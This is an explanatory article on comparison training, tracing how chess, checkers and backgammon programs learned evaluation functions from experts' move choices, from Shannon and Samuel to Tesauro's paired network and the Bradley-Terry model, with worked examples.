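# Learning an evaluation function from expert choices: comparison training and its successors

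## Evaluation functions and expert choices

Comparison training is a machine-learning method that uses records of an expert's choices to teach a program to choose among options. The program learns a formula that scores each option, and training adjusts the formula until the expert's choice scores higher than the options the expert passed over. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, named the method in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, a 1988 paper on backgammon. A checkers program had used much the same idea in the 1960s. Chess and shogi programs have also used comparison training, and a closely related method now trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.

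The method is useful because records of expert play are plentiful but rarely include what a chess program most needs, which is an evaluation of each position. A typical record uses the text format that readers of the newsgroup rec.games.chess set out in the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), and usually lists only the moves and the result. By mid-2026, the chess site Lichess had released 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess. Only about 6% of them include evaluations, which come from the chess engine Stockfish rather than the players. In one sample record on the site, a titled player with 14 seconds left moves a knight to d2 on move eleven, and Stockfish's evaluation goes from 0.12 of a pawn in Black's favour to 3.15. Without the engine's evaluations, the record would not show that the move was a blunder.

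### Scoring a chess position

An evaluation function gives each position a single number, and a program uses those numbers to choose its move. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wrote one out as an illustration:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's, though Shannon wrote the two counts separately. In order, the letters cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, then doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and finally mobility, the number of legal moves available. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. If White has one more knight, two fewer pawns, one more doubled pawn and ten more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

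Shannon admitted that the weights 0.5 and 0.1 were his own rough estimates. In principle, chess has an exact evaluation function that labels every position won, drawn or lost. Computing it from the opening position would require following about 10^120 continuations to the end of the game. Programmers therefore have to use an approximate function, with weights chosen by a person or a training procedure.

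The simplest way to use such a function is to try each legal move, score the resulting position and play the move with the highest score. This goes wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen takes Black's, White is nine points ahead only until Black takes back. Programs deal with this by searching further ahead before scoring. Shannon's example has three White moves with three Black replies to each. If Black always picks the reply worst for White, the three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the one that scores +1. Search depth is measured in plies, and a ply is one move by one player. Samuel used the same unit in a 1959 paper on checkers, where a ply of 2 is the program's own move and the reply it expects. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so searching just two plies means scoring about a thousand positions.

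A policy is any rule that maps a position to a move, or to probabilities over moves. Search combined with an evaluation function is a policy, but a policy doesn't have to use either. Shannon, who used the word "strategy", gave two examples, both terrible: numbering the legal moves and always playing the first, and picking a legal move at random.

The terms reward and value come from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error. Reward is the quantity an agent pursues. For chess, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* sets the reward at +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The chapter warns against rewarding captures, because a program might then find ways to take pieces while losing the game. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, defines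 value as the total reward an agent can expect from a position onward. If White wins 60% of the time from some middlegame position, draws 30% and loses 10%, the reward at that moment is 0 and the value for White is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Those percentages depend on who plays the rest of the game, so the same position can have a higher value for a master than for a beginner.

An evaluation function doesn't have to estimate value to choose moves, because only the order of its scores matters. Doubling all of Shannon's weights, or adding seven to every score, would not change the program's moves. For predicting how often White will win, the size of the scores matters too, but a record of choices provides much less information about size than about order.

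### What to ask of the expert

The most direct approach is to have an expert score every option in every training position and train the program to reproduce the scores. Before comparison training, Tesauro and Sejnowski took this approach with 3,202 positions in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*. Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. Most of the moves never got a score, because no human expert could comment on all of them. Tesauro later gave up on the approach, arguing that it took too long and that experts don't think in absolute scores. In chess, at 30 legal moves a turn, an expert would have to give 1,200 scores to cover one player's side of a 40-move game, nearly all of them for moves that nobody would seriously consider.

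Imitation, or behaviour cloning, requires much less of the expert, who only has to play. The system is given a position and trained to produce the expert's move directly, by reducing a measure of how far its moves depart from the expert's. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the target as a "hard label" because the learner receives the chosen action and no information about how close the others came. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes explicit the assumption that the expert acts optimally. Imitation is not in general intended to produce a system that outplays the expert, though Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list some exceptions.

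Comparison training also lets the expert play as usual, but it extracts more information from each move. It requires the evaluation function to score the position after the expert's move higher than the position after every other legal move. Each requirement is a preference, a statement that one option is better than another, but not by how much. One recorded move with 30 legal options yields 29 preferences, and 40 such moves yield 1,160. The preferences don't rank the rejected moves against each other.

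Comparison training needs a record of the alternatives as well as the expert's choice. This is easy in chess, where a program can generate the legal moves from the rules, but harder elsewhere. Tesauro hoped to see the method used for decisions such as the treatment of a disease, where somebody would have to write down which other treatments the doctor could have picked. Like imitation, comparison training also relies to some extent on the expert being right. When two moves are equally good, the expert's choice produces a false preference for one over the other. The knight move to d2 would produce many false preferences, because the blunder would have to score higher than each sounder move.

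Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert acts from learning why, and they assign the second task to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. An evaluation function fitted to an expert's choices falls somewhere between the two, because it ranks the options but may or may not reflect the expert's ultimate goal. Work from 1998 onward made precise how many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

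### One choice, worked through

Suppose a master playing White has three moves available. Two features describe the position after each one: x1 is White's lead in pawns, and x2 is White's lead in mobility, counted in tens of legal moves. The score is w1·x1 + w2·x2, a simplified version of Shannon's formula. The master picks A = (2, 1) over B = (1, 3) and C = (0, 2).

- A outscores B if 2w1 + w2 > w1 + 3w2, which means w1 > 2w2.
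- A outscores C if 2w1 + w2 > 2w2, which means 2w1 > w2.

The first inequality requires a pawn to be worth more than twenty extra legal moves. Shannon's guess of one point per pawn and 0.1 per legal move doesn't satisfy it. Both weights are 1 in these units, so A gets 3, B gets 4, and the program would play B. Training would have to raise w1 relative to w2. The second inequality adds nothing when w2 is positive and matters only if mobility counts against White.

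The master never had to choose between D = (1, 1) and E = (0, 3). D outscores E if w1 + w2 > 3w2, which again simplifies to w1 > 2w2, so every weighting that fits the master's choice also puts D above E. The conditions match because moving from E to D gains a pawn and loses twenty moves of mobility, just as moving from B to A does.

The master's choice does not determine whether F = (2, 0) scores higher than G = (1, 3). F scores higher only if w1 > 3w2, which means that a pawn outweighs thirty moves, and the choice implies only that it outweighs twenty. Weights of (5, 1) and (2.5, 1) both fit the choice, but the first gives F 10 points to G's 8, while the second gives F 5 points to G's 5.5.

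| Option | Weights (1, 1): do not fit | Weights (2.5, 1): fit | Weights (5, 1): fit | Weights (1, −2): fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 3 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| B = (1, 3) | 4 | 5.5 | 8 | −5 |
| C = (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| D = (1, 1) | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | −1 |
| E = (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| F = (2, 0) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| G = (1, 3) | 4 | 5.5 | 8 | −5 |

The last column looks absurd to a chess player because it penalises mobility, but it is consistent with the master's single choice. These weights also reverse the order of B and C, the two rejected moves. A designer who knows that mobility is good can rule out such weights, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the record.

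Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) name these situations in *Ordinal regression revisited*. They work on tools that help people rank alternatives by several criteria, and they use "value function" for what a chess programmer would call an evaluation function. A preference is necessary if it holds under every function compatible with the stated comparisons, and possible if it holds under at least one. The preference for D over E is necessary, while F over G and G over F are both possible. Each informative new comparison adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) classifies pairs using linear programming, a standard way of checking whether any set of numbers satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

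The result for D and E, however, assumes that the score is a weighted sum, in which the first pawn of a lead counts as much as the second. Greco and colleagues allow any score that adds up one non-decreasing function per feature. A one-pawn lead could then be worth 0 and a two-pawn lead 5, with each unit of mobility still worth 1. A would score 6, B 3 and C 2, which fits the master's choice, but D would score 1 and E 3, so the result for D and E would no longer hold. The conclusions we can draw about unseen pairs therefore depend on the form of the function as well as on the expert's choice.

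Numerical scores would have given the program more information. If the master had rated A at 11 and B at 8, two equations would fix the weights at 5 and 1, and F would beat G. But if each rating had been off by one point, at 10 and 9, the weights would be 4.2 and 1.6, and G would beat F by 9.0 to 8.4. The master picks A over B either way, so that error would not change a record of the choice, though the record leaves F and G undecided. A program that has to play still needs one weighting, which will decide between F and G on a basis the master did not supply.

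A stored list of entries like "in this position, play A" settles neither pair. Shannon considered a dictionary with a master's move for each of roughly 10^43 positions and dismissed it as unfeasible. Any shorter list has no entry for most of the positions a program will meet. A trained imitator does better because it will produce some move in a position it has never seen, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count this kind of generalisation among the main attractions of the approach. But nothing built into a network that maps positions directly to moves makes it treat the same trade of mobility for a pawn consistently.

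The example has two features and one consistent expert. Real programs have many features and thousands of recorded choices. There may be no single weighting that satisfies all of those choices, so someone has to decide which violations to tolerate. It is also unclear whether the master's move should outscore the others in the current position, since the master may have chosen it for a position several plies later. Game results are another source of training data, and they may confirm the experts' choices or show that some were mistaken. With millions of games to copy, a program that only imitates moves might learn everything it would have learned from a score, or there might be tasks where only a score helps. A master choosing a move is also doing something different from a person who reads two answers from a language model and marks the better one, even if the same inequality can represent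 both.

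## Samuel's checkers program and book moves, 1959 to 1974

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, began writing checkers programs in the early 1950s to study machine learning. By 1959 his program scored positions with a weighted sum of features, much as Shannon had proposed for chess, and learned the weights from its own games. After each move it searched from the current position, compared the resulting score with the one it had computed a move earlier, and changed the weights to narrow the difference. After 28 games against a second copy of itself, it had become a better-than-average player, though the learning was erratic.

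Samuel's program learned slowly from playing games, at about one move a minute, and it was hard to tell which positions were responsible when the advantage shifted. A spectacular capture often depends on quiet moves several turns earlier, but the program tended to credit the position just before the capture.

Samuel also had records of games between masters, copied from checkers books, but at first he used them only to test the program and deliberately kept it from learning from them. At each turn the program picked a move, counted the legal moves it rated below the master's (L) and above it (H), then played the master's move. Samuel summarised the counts as (L − H)/(L + H), which is 1 if the program always rates the master's move highest and −1 if it always rates it lowest. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) described a program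 that trained on the masters' moves and used the same formula to calculate its weights.

### Learning weights from the books

Samuel's training material consisted of about 250,000 board positions on magnetic tape, most of them from drawn games. When one side had won, he used only the winner's moves, presumably because the loser had made a mistake somewhere.

When it learned from book moves, the program could process 300 to 600 moves a minute. It could study 250,000 positions in 7 to 14 hours, compared with almost six months at one move a minute. Much of the speed came from doing little or no search, since the program no longer needed a deep search to evaluate a position. The credit problem also became easier because each position came with a book move as the answer. The program always played that move before going on, so from the start it studied positions from strong games rather than ones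 caused by its own early blunders.

The procedure for finding the weights was very simple:

1. Try each legal move. If a capture is pending, search ahead until the exchange is over.
2. Record the value of every feature in each resulting position. With nine legal moves and 27 features, this gives a table of nine rows and 27 columns, in which one row belongs to the book move.
3. Take each column separately. Add one to that feature's L for every alternative with a lower value than the book move, and one to its H for every alternative with a higher value. Ties add nothing.
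4. After many positions, set the feature's weight to C = (L − H)/(L + H).

Suppose the book move has a value of 3 on some feature and the three alternatives have values of 1, 2 and 5. Two are lower and one is higher, so L = 2, H = 1 and C = 1/3. If the book move in the next position has a lower value than both alternatives, the running totals become L = 2 and H = 3, and C drops to −1/5. Samuel tried several more elaborate ways of accumulating totals and was surprised that this one worked best. Each addition to L or H records one comparison between the expert's choice and an alternative, so later researchers grouped the procedure with methods that learn from preferences between positions.

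Samuel divided the game into six phases by the number of pieces left on the board and learned separate weights for each. One feature, GUARD, measured whether a player had complete control of the back row, where the opponent's pieces would otherwise become kings. Its weight rose from 0.33 in the first phase to 0.81 in the fifth. These weights mean that when an alternative differed from the book move on this feature, the book move had the higher value about two times in three in the first phase and about nine times in ten in the fifth.

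In 1965 the program used these weights, learned from roughly 150,000 book moves, against the world champion, W. F. Hellman. Hellman won all four games played by mail, and a hurried game played in person ended in a draw.

### What the counts leave out

In the worked example above, C would still be 1/3 if the alternative with a value of 5 had a value of 50, because the counts record only the direction of each difference, not its size. They also cover each feature separately, although an expert often accepts a loss on one feature for a gain on another.

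In the earlier chess example, the master picked A = (2, 1) over B = (1, 3) and C = (0, 2), with pawns listed first and mobility second. Both alternatives are lower than A on pawns and higher on mobility, so the weights are 1 and −1. These weights put A first, with a score of 1 against −2 for each of the others. But they also treat mobility as a fault, when the master may only have thought that a pawn was worth more than the extra mobility. Over thousands of positions, choices in which the master could gain mobility without losing material would raise its weight. If masters regularly give up mobility to win material, though, its weight will stay too low however many games the program studies.

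The weights can even fail to reproduce the choices they came from. Suppose there are five positions with one alternative each. In four of them, the only difference is that the book move has one more point of centre control. In the fifth, the master gives up two points of centre control to keep the back row guarded, which is worth one point on the guard feature. For centre control L = 4 and H = 1, so the weight is 0.6. For the guard L = 1 and H = 0, so the weight is 1. In the fifth position the alternative now scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the book move scores 1, so the program picks the alternative. Weights of 0.4 and 1 would have fitted all five choices. Finding them requires looking at both features together and checking whether the total score favours the book move, which Samuel's procedure never does.

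The same error appears if the fifth position involves only one point of centre control but the list of features measures centre control twice under different names. Each copy gets a weight of 0.6, and together they outweigh the guard. Samuel saw signs of a similar problem in play. The program drew five games and lost one against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion, using 15 features. A checkers analyst then picked the program's six worst moves, and Samuel had the program choose again in those positions. Using 20 features brought no improvement, but cutting the list to 10 gave distinctly better moves in two of the six. He suspected that many weak features were together overriding a strong one, and he considered raising each C to a higher power to shrink the small weights. Six positions are too few to confirm his suspicion, and Samuel pointed out that the shorter list might have caused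 worse mistakes elsewhere.

### Signature tables

A weighted sum of separate features also can't represent how they interact, whatever the weights. It adds the same amount for a guarded back row whatever else is on the board, although the guard might matter much less once the opponent has several kings. Samuel had tried adding terms for pairs of features, but there were too many pairs, and he thought larger combinations mattered too.

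The first workable compromise came from Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, who also described a refinement of Samuel's learning process in *A New Machine-Learning Technique Applied to the Game of Checkers* (1966). He proposed putting related features into small groups and storing a separate value for every combination within a group. In an early version, each group had five features, and each feature was + if the player was ahead on it, − if behind, and 0 if level. A position might have the signature + − 0 − − for one group. There are 3^5 = 243 possible signatures, so a table with 243 entries covers every interaction among the five features. The program looked up one entry in each of eight such tables and added the results.

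Samuel then arranged the tables in levels. In the version he tested most fully, 27 features fed nine tables of 105 entries each. Their outputs, each rounded to one of five values, fed three tables of 125 entries each. The outputs of those three, each rounded to one of seven values, fed a final table of 343 entries that gave the score. This took 1,663 entries for each phase of the game, whereas a single table covering all combinations of the 27 features would have needed about 1.6 × 10^18 entries.

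The program filled the tables from book moves by keeping two totals, A and D, for each signature. In each position, it added 1 to a signature's D for every alternative that had that signature, and added n to the A of the book move's signature, where n is the number of alternatives in that position. The signature's table entry was C = (A − D)/(A + D).

Suppose the book move has four alternatives, one that shares its signature and three that share a different one. The first signature gets A = 4 and D = 1, so C = 0.6, and the second gets A = 0 and D = 3, so C = −1. With a credit of only 1 for the book move, the first signature would score 0, even though the expert had chosen a position with that signature. Over a whole library of games, rejected moves far outnumber chosen ones, so with that credit and eight alternatives per position, a signature equally common among both would score (1 − 8)/(1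 + 8) = −0.78. Crediting the book move with n, the number of alternatives, corrects for this, and an entry becomes positive only if the signature appears more often among book moves than we would expect from the number of alternatives. Samuel's reason for the rule was that a rejected move might still be good, so one rejection should count for less than one choice. He also noted that the rule keeps the A and D totals of each table equal.

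The tables needed far more data than the weighted sum because each entry had to collect its own counts. Some entries were still empty after 100,000 positions. Samuel had hoped that signatures missing from master games would be equally rare in the program's own games, but a search also examines many positions that no master would enter. He filled gaps with estimates, for example by finding the signature with every sign reversed and negating its value. Without the estimates, the program played erratically until it had studied a great many moves.

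### From 38% to 64%

Samuel compared the two kinds of evaluation function in a single training run, using the same 27 features for both and searching only one ply unless captures were pending. He measured each function with (L − H)/(L + H), now applied to its total score, and counted ties as H.

| Book moves analysed | Signature tables | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 2,705 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
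| 10,762 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 173,091 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A figure of 0.26 means that the weighted sum scored 63% of the alternatives below the book move. For the tables, the share was 74%. The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, so more games would not have helped it. Samuel's run could not show whether the limit came from using a weighted sum or from setting its weights with feature-by-feature counts. Fitting all the weights together might have raised the figure above 0.26 with the same 27 features.

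These figures count alternatives, but a player cares about which move comes first. Samuel therefore also tested the trained tables on 895 representative moves and counted how many alternatives scored at least as high as the book move. No alternative did in 38% of the positions, which is the program's agreement rate. One did in 26%, two in 16%, three in 10%, and more than three in the remaining 10%. Samuel estimated that a player typically had about six options per turn after allowing for forced captures, so a program choosing at random would agree with the book very roughly one time in six.

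Samuel then added the first two figures, 38% and 26%. Since positions often have two equally acceptable moves, he argued, the total of 64% was a reasonable estimate of how often the program would make an acceptable move without searching ahead. But the total measures how often the book move came first or second. Treating it as the rate of acceptable moves assumes that whenever exactly one move matched or beat the book move, that move was also good. If only half of those moves were good, the rate would be 38 + 13 = 51%. The true figure could also be higher than 64%, because the program's top-ranked move might have been sound in some of the positions where two or more moves outscored the book's. An expert could have settled the question by judging the program's top-ranked move in each position where it differed from the book's, but Samuel gave no such judgements.

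Samuel added that the program followed the book much more often when it searched ahead, though he gave no percentage.

Griffith returned to the subject in *A comparison and evaluation of three machine learning procedures* (1974), which compared evaluation functions for checkers, again by how well they matched experts' choices. This measure is convenient because it tests the evaluation function by itself, without playing whole games in which a good search might make up for a poor evaluation. But it penalizes an evaluation function for choosing a better move than the expert's.

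### If the book move is not the best

Both the training and the tests treat the recorded move as the only correct one, though Samuel knew that it might not be. He argued that the evaluation should still converge towards the best one the features allow if the program studies enough moves, the books are usually right and each move causes only a small adjustment.

The arithmetic of the linear method supports him when the errors are random. If a fraction e of the comparisons for a feature are counted the wrong way round, the expected value of C becomes (1 − 2e) × C. If one comparison in ten is wrong, a weight of 0.6 drops to 0.48 and one of 0.3 drops to 0.24. Every weight shrinks by a fifth, so the program would play exactly the same moves. Equally good moves also do little harm if masters choose between them at random, because false preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

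Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If two openings are equally good but masters nearly always play the fashionable one, any feature that distinguishes it will get too much weight. Errors that affect some features more than others will also change the relative weights, and training on more games of the same kind will only make the program repeat the mistake more consistently. Some of the errors in Samuel's data may have been of this kind. The checkers books printed certain losing moves as warnings, and the operators who punched the games onto cards in about 1954 entered them along with the good moves.

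Samuel returned to the subject after a match in May 1977, in which a 1970 version of his program played two games against a newer program by Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott of Duke University and did badly in both before time ran out. Samuel's program had learned an evaluation function from thousands of book moves. It also stored a catalogue of book positions with a recommended move for each, which it played whenever the position came up. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (1977), Samuel wrote that errors in the evaluation function were "more or less swamped out" by the larger number of correct moves. A wrong move in the catalogue stayed there, and the program would play it if that exact position came up. Samuel thought this had probably happened in one of the two games.

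In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), an unpublished sequel to his two checkers papers, Samuel was less pleased with the evaluation function. In 1967 he had expected signature tables to be vastly superior to the weighted sum after longer training. Those hopes "were never realized", because even players well below master level discovered the program's weaknesses and steered it into positions that it played very badly. The tables had agreed with the book moves clearly more often than the weighted sum had, but this was a poor predictor of how the program would play against opponents looking for its weaknesses.

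Samuel now thought that the program had too little information to learn from. It had the expert's move but not the reasons for it, so it had to credit or debit all the features of a position more or less indiscriminately and rely on the volume of examples to sort them out. He called the resulting improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of the method's merit. He had also come to doubt that most positions have a best move. When he asked masters to justify their choices, they struggled, usually because several moves just seemed less bad than the rest. He proposed asking them instead what was wrong with the moves they had rejected, because bad moves are more common than good ones, the reasons against them are often obvious, and a master who is not used to the question is less likely to have a stock answer.

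## Tesauro's comparison training in backgammon, 1988

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice and move their pieces, called men, around a board with 24 locations. A man alone at a location is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more men at a location make a point, where the opponent cannot land. The dice have 21 distinct rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Most players and programs therefore look only a move or two ahead and rely on judging positions well, which makes backgammon a good test of an evaluation function.

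### The network that learned from scores

Before Tesauro tried comparison training, he and Sejnowski had trained a neural network on moves that Tesauro scored by hand. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and adjustable weights on the connections determine the result. Theirs had 459 inputs describing the board before and after a move, and one output, the move's score. One or two layers of hidden units in between could respond to combinations of inputs. They trained the network with back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the output and changes the weight to reduce that error.

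Much of the work was in deciding how to describe the board to the network. In an early version, one input turned on whenever a move changed the number of men at a location and left at least two there. This input did not distinguish making a valuable new point from adding men to an old one, so the network learned to pile up men. Tesauro and Sejnowski replaced it with separate inputs for the kinds of move that players have names for, such as "slotting" and "stripping" a point. They also added eight features calculated in advance, including the chance that the opponent would hit a blot. The best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, compared with 41% for a network without the eight features.

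The network also scored each move without any information about the other moves available. *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989) gives an example in which White is far behind and can either hit a blot or make a good point near home. White has to hit, because another chance is unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored hitting at 0.95 and making the point at 0.98. Making the point would have been right with no blot to hit, as in most similar training positions. Giving this one move a large negative score in the training data did not correct the error, which took about 20 specially constructed positions to fix.

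The network's worst fault was blundering. It beat Tesauro 11 games to 9, but in nine of the 20 games it made at least one mistake as serious as dropping a piece in chess. Lucky dice saved it in five of those nine, and Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated its real chance of beating an expert at 35% to 40%. They thought the mistakes fell into clear categories with understandable causes, but Tesauro later wrote that an alarming fraction of the blunders seemed random.

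Most legal moves had no score, and Tesauro and Sejnowski sometimes showed the network one of these with a target drawn at random between −65 and +35. They chose this range because they assumed that a move the expert hadn't mentioned was more likely bad than good. These crude targets helped, since the network won only 45% of its games against Gammontool when trained without them.

### Recording choices instead

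Tesauro objected that scoring moves takes too long. Even an expert who cares only about the good moves has to score bad ones too, because a network trained without them tends to give every move a high score. He put more weight on his other objection, that experts compare the best few candidates instead of thinking in absolute scores. The scale from −100 to +100 already partly allowed for this, since Tesauro and Sejnowski had asked for the strength of a move relative to the others. They thought it too hard for anyone to put an absolute number on a position.

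For comparison training, Tesauro played 400 games against himself and recorded only the move he preferred in each position. This gave every rejected move a definite target, so he did not have to invent one.

The new network takes two positions as input, each the result of a legal move, and produces a single output, whose target is 1 if the left position is better and 0 if the right one is. It no longer needs the hand-built inputs for slotting and stripping, because it compares finished positions regardless of how the men got there. But training is slower, because Tesauro presented about 2n comparisons for a position with n legal moves, or roughly 40 when n is 20, whereas the older method used three or four scored moves.

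Tesauro pointed out that the trained program can choose among n moves with about n comparisons. It compares the first two moves, keeps the winner, compares it with the third, and continues to the end of the list. For 20 moves, this takes 19 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. The method only works if the comparisons are consistent with each other.

### Ruling out cycles

In an ordinary network, every hidden unit receives input from both positions, so it can respond to a feature on the left combined with a different feature on the right. Suppose that position a results from hitting a blot, b from making a strong point, and c from playing safe. From different parts of the training data, the network might learn that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. With a cycle like this, the last option on the list always wins, so the program's move would depend on the order in which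 it listed its options. In the order a, b, c, position a beats b and then loses to c, while in the order b, c, a, position b beats c and then loses to a.

An ordinary network can also rank the same pair inconsistently, rating a above b when a is on the left and b above a when they are swapped.

Tesauro prevented both faults by dividing the network into two halves. One half receives only position a and the other only position b, and no hidden unit is connected to both. Let W1 and W2 be the weights from the two positions to their hidden units, and W3 and W4 the weights from those hidden units to the output. Tesauro required that W1 = W2 and W3 = −W4. The proof of consistency is short:

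1. Write h for the calculation that the hidden units perform. The left half sends the output unit a single number, s(a) = W3·h(W1·a).
2. The right half sends W4·h(W2·b). Since W4 = −W3 and W2 = W1, this equals −W3·h(W1·b), which is −s(b).
3. The output unit therefore receives s(a) − s(b) and favours a exactly when s(a) is greater than s(b).
4. Swapping the positions changes the input to s(b) − s(a). The sign flips, so the same position wins from either side.
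5. If a beats b and b beats c, then s(a) > s(b) > s(c), so a beats c. A cycle would require s(a) to be greater than itself.

The output unit must not add a constant of its own. If it added 0.2, two positions with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would give 0.3 in one order and 0.1 in the other. Both are positive, so the position on the left would win either way. *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (2019) includes this condition in a general theorem. Any network can serve as the shared half if the output unit has no constant term, its output has the same sign as its input, and flipping the input's sign flips only the output's sign.

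Separating the halves rules out cycles. *SortNet* (2023) describes a comparator that reads both positions together and shares weights so that its outputs swap when the inputs do, but this symmetry alone doesn't prevent a cycle. The designers of a related network, CmpNN, allowed cycles on purpose. According to *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), they thought cycles could be useful for modelling some voting rules, under which a majority may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

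Ruling out cyclic preferences should do no harm in backgammon. Once we fix how both sides will play, each position has a definite expected payoff, and ranking positions by payoff can't produce a cycle. If an expert's recorded choices do form one, at least one of them is a mistake. The restriction matters when the preferences themselves are cyclic. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) reports that, in tests on artificial preferences, a network restricted to score differences failed when the preferences had a strong component that no difference of scores can represent.

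### An evaluation function nobody taught

The number s(a) depends only on position a, so each half of the network is an evaluation function. Tesauro never gave the network a score for any position, but it learned to produce scores because its design allowed no other way to reproduce his preferences.

After training, the program therefore no longer needs to compare positions in pairs. It can score each position with one half of the network and play the move with the highest score. Keymeulen and de Gerlache used this approach for the Belgian airline Sabena in *Comparison Training for a Rescheduling Problem in Neural Networks*. When a pilot became unavailable, a scheduling program listed the legally possible substitutes and the airline's staff picked one. Keymeulen and de Gerlache watched the staff for 15 days, described each candidate by 15 numbers and trained a paired network on the choices.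 They then used one half of the network to score new candidates.

Tesauro called the evaluation "absolute" and thought it would help with the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes. The opponent must accept or resign, so both players need to know how likely they are to win. Each position gets its own score, but the scores don't necessarily measure winning chances. Training uses only the differences between scores, so it can't determine a zero point. Tesauro also trained separate networks for different types of position, and nothing in the training put their scores on a common scale.

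Another problem is that both positions in a training pair are reachable from the same position with the same roll. If the score is a weighted sum, any feature with the same value in both positions cancels out, and its weight doesn't change. White's move leaves Black's men where they are unless it hits one, so the weights for Black's men change only when one move hits and the other doesn't, or when the two moves hit different men. Yet who is winning depends crucially on how far Black has advanced. A network could therefore choose moves very well and still be a poor guide to doubling. Tesauro's later program TD-Gammon learned from the results of games instead.

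### From score differences to probabilities

The output unit converts the difference between the scores into a number from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is with the logistic function:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

This is the same formula as in the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In their model, each item has a positive "worth" π, and the probability that a person picks i over j is π_i/(π_i + π_j). Writing each worth as e^s and dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(s_i) gives the logistic formula. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, wrote that he became interested in the subject through taste tests, where people find it easier to judge a few samples at a time. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the model in the late 1920s for rating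 chess players.

In one taste test that Bradley analysed, people made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The fitted worths of versions 1 to 4 were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model predicts that people will pick version 2 over version 1 with probability 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108) = 0.83, and they did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the model predicts that 62% of people would prefer version 3.

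*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to arrive at the formula. One starts from the assumption that odds multiply. If a beats b with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If b beats c with the same odds, a should beat c with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For any reference item r, we can define s(a) as the log odds that a beats r. The log odds of a over b are the log odds of a over r plus those of r over b, which is s(a) − s(b). So if odds multiply, every item has a Bradley-Terry score. This assumption is stronger than the absence of cycles, which would allow a to beat c with any probability above one half.

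The model suits expert choices less well than taste tests. The rate at which taste testers disagree determines how far apart the scores should be, but an expert usually chooses only once in each position. If one option wins every comparison, no finite score fits best, because a larger lead always brings the predicted probability closer to 1. A network partly avoids this problem because it uses the same weights for thousands of positions, so a change that improves the fit to one choice may worsen the fit to others.

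The expert also made one choice from n options, and comparison training treats it as n − 1 separate comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues show that Luce's choice axiom extends the model to larger sets, where an option's probability of being chosen is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options. With three equally good options, each has a probability of 1/3, but two independent comparisons would both favour a particular option with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Multiplying the pairwise probabilities therefore doesn't give the probability of the expert's choice, though the order of the scores still shows which option the network ranks first.

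### One update

Suppose the expert's chosen position has a score of 0.2 and an alternative has 0.5. The difference is −0.3, so the predicted probability of the expert's choice is p = 0.426. A common measure of the error is the log loss, −ln(p), which is 0.85 here and would be 0 if the network were certain of the expert's choice. To reduce it, training raises the chosen score and lowers the other, both in proportion to 1 − p = 0.574. With a step of 0.5, each score moves by 0.287:

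- The chosen score goes from 0.2 to about 0.487.
- The other score goes from 0.5 to about 0.213.
- The probability of the expert's choice rises to 0.568, and the loss falls to 0.57.

This example changes the scores directly, whereas a real network changes its weights, which also affects the scores of many other positions. If the score is a weighted sum of features, each weight changes by the step size times (1 − p) times the difference between the two positions' values for the corresponding feature.

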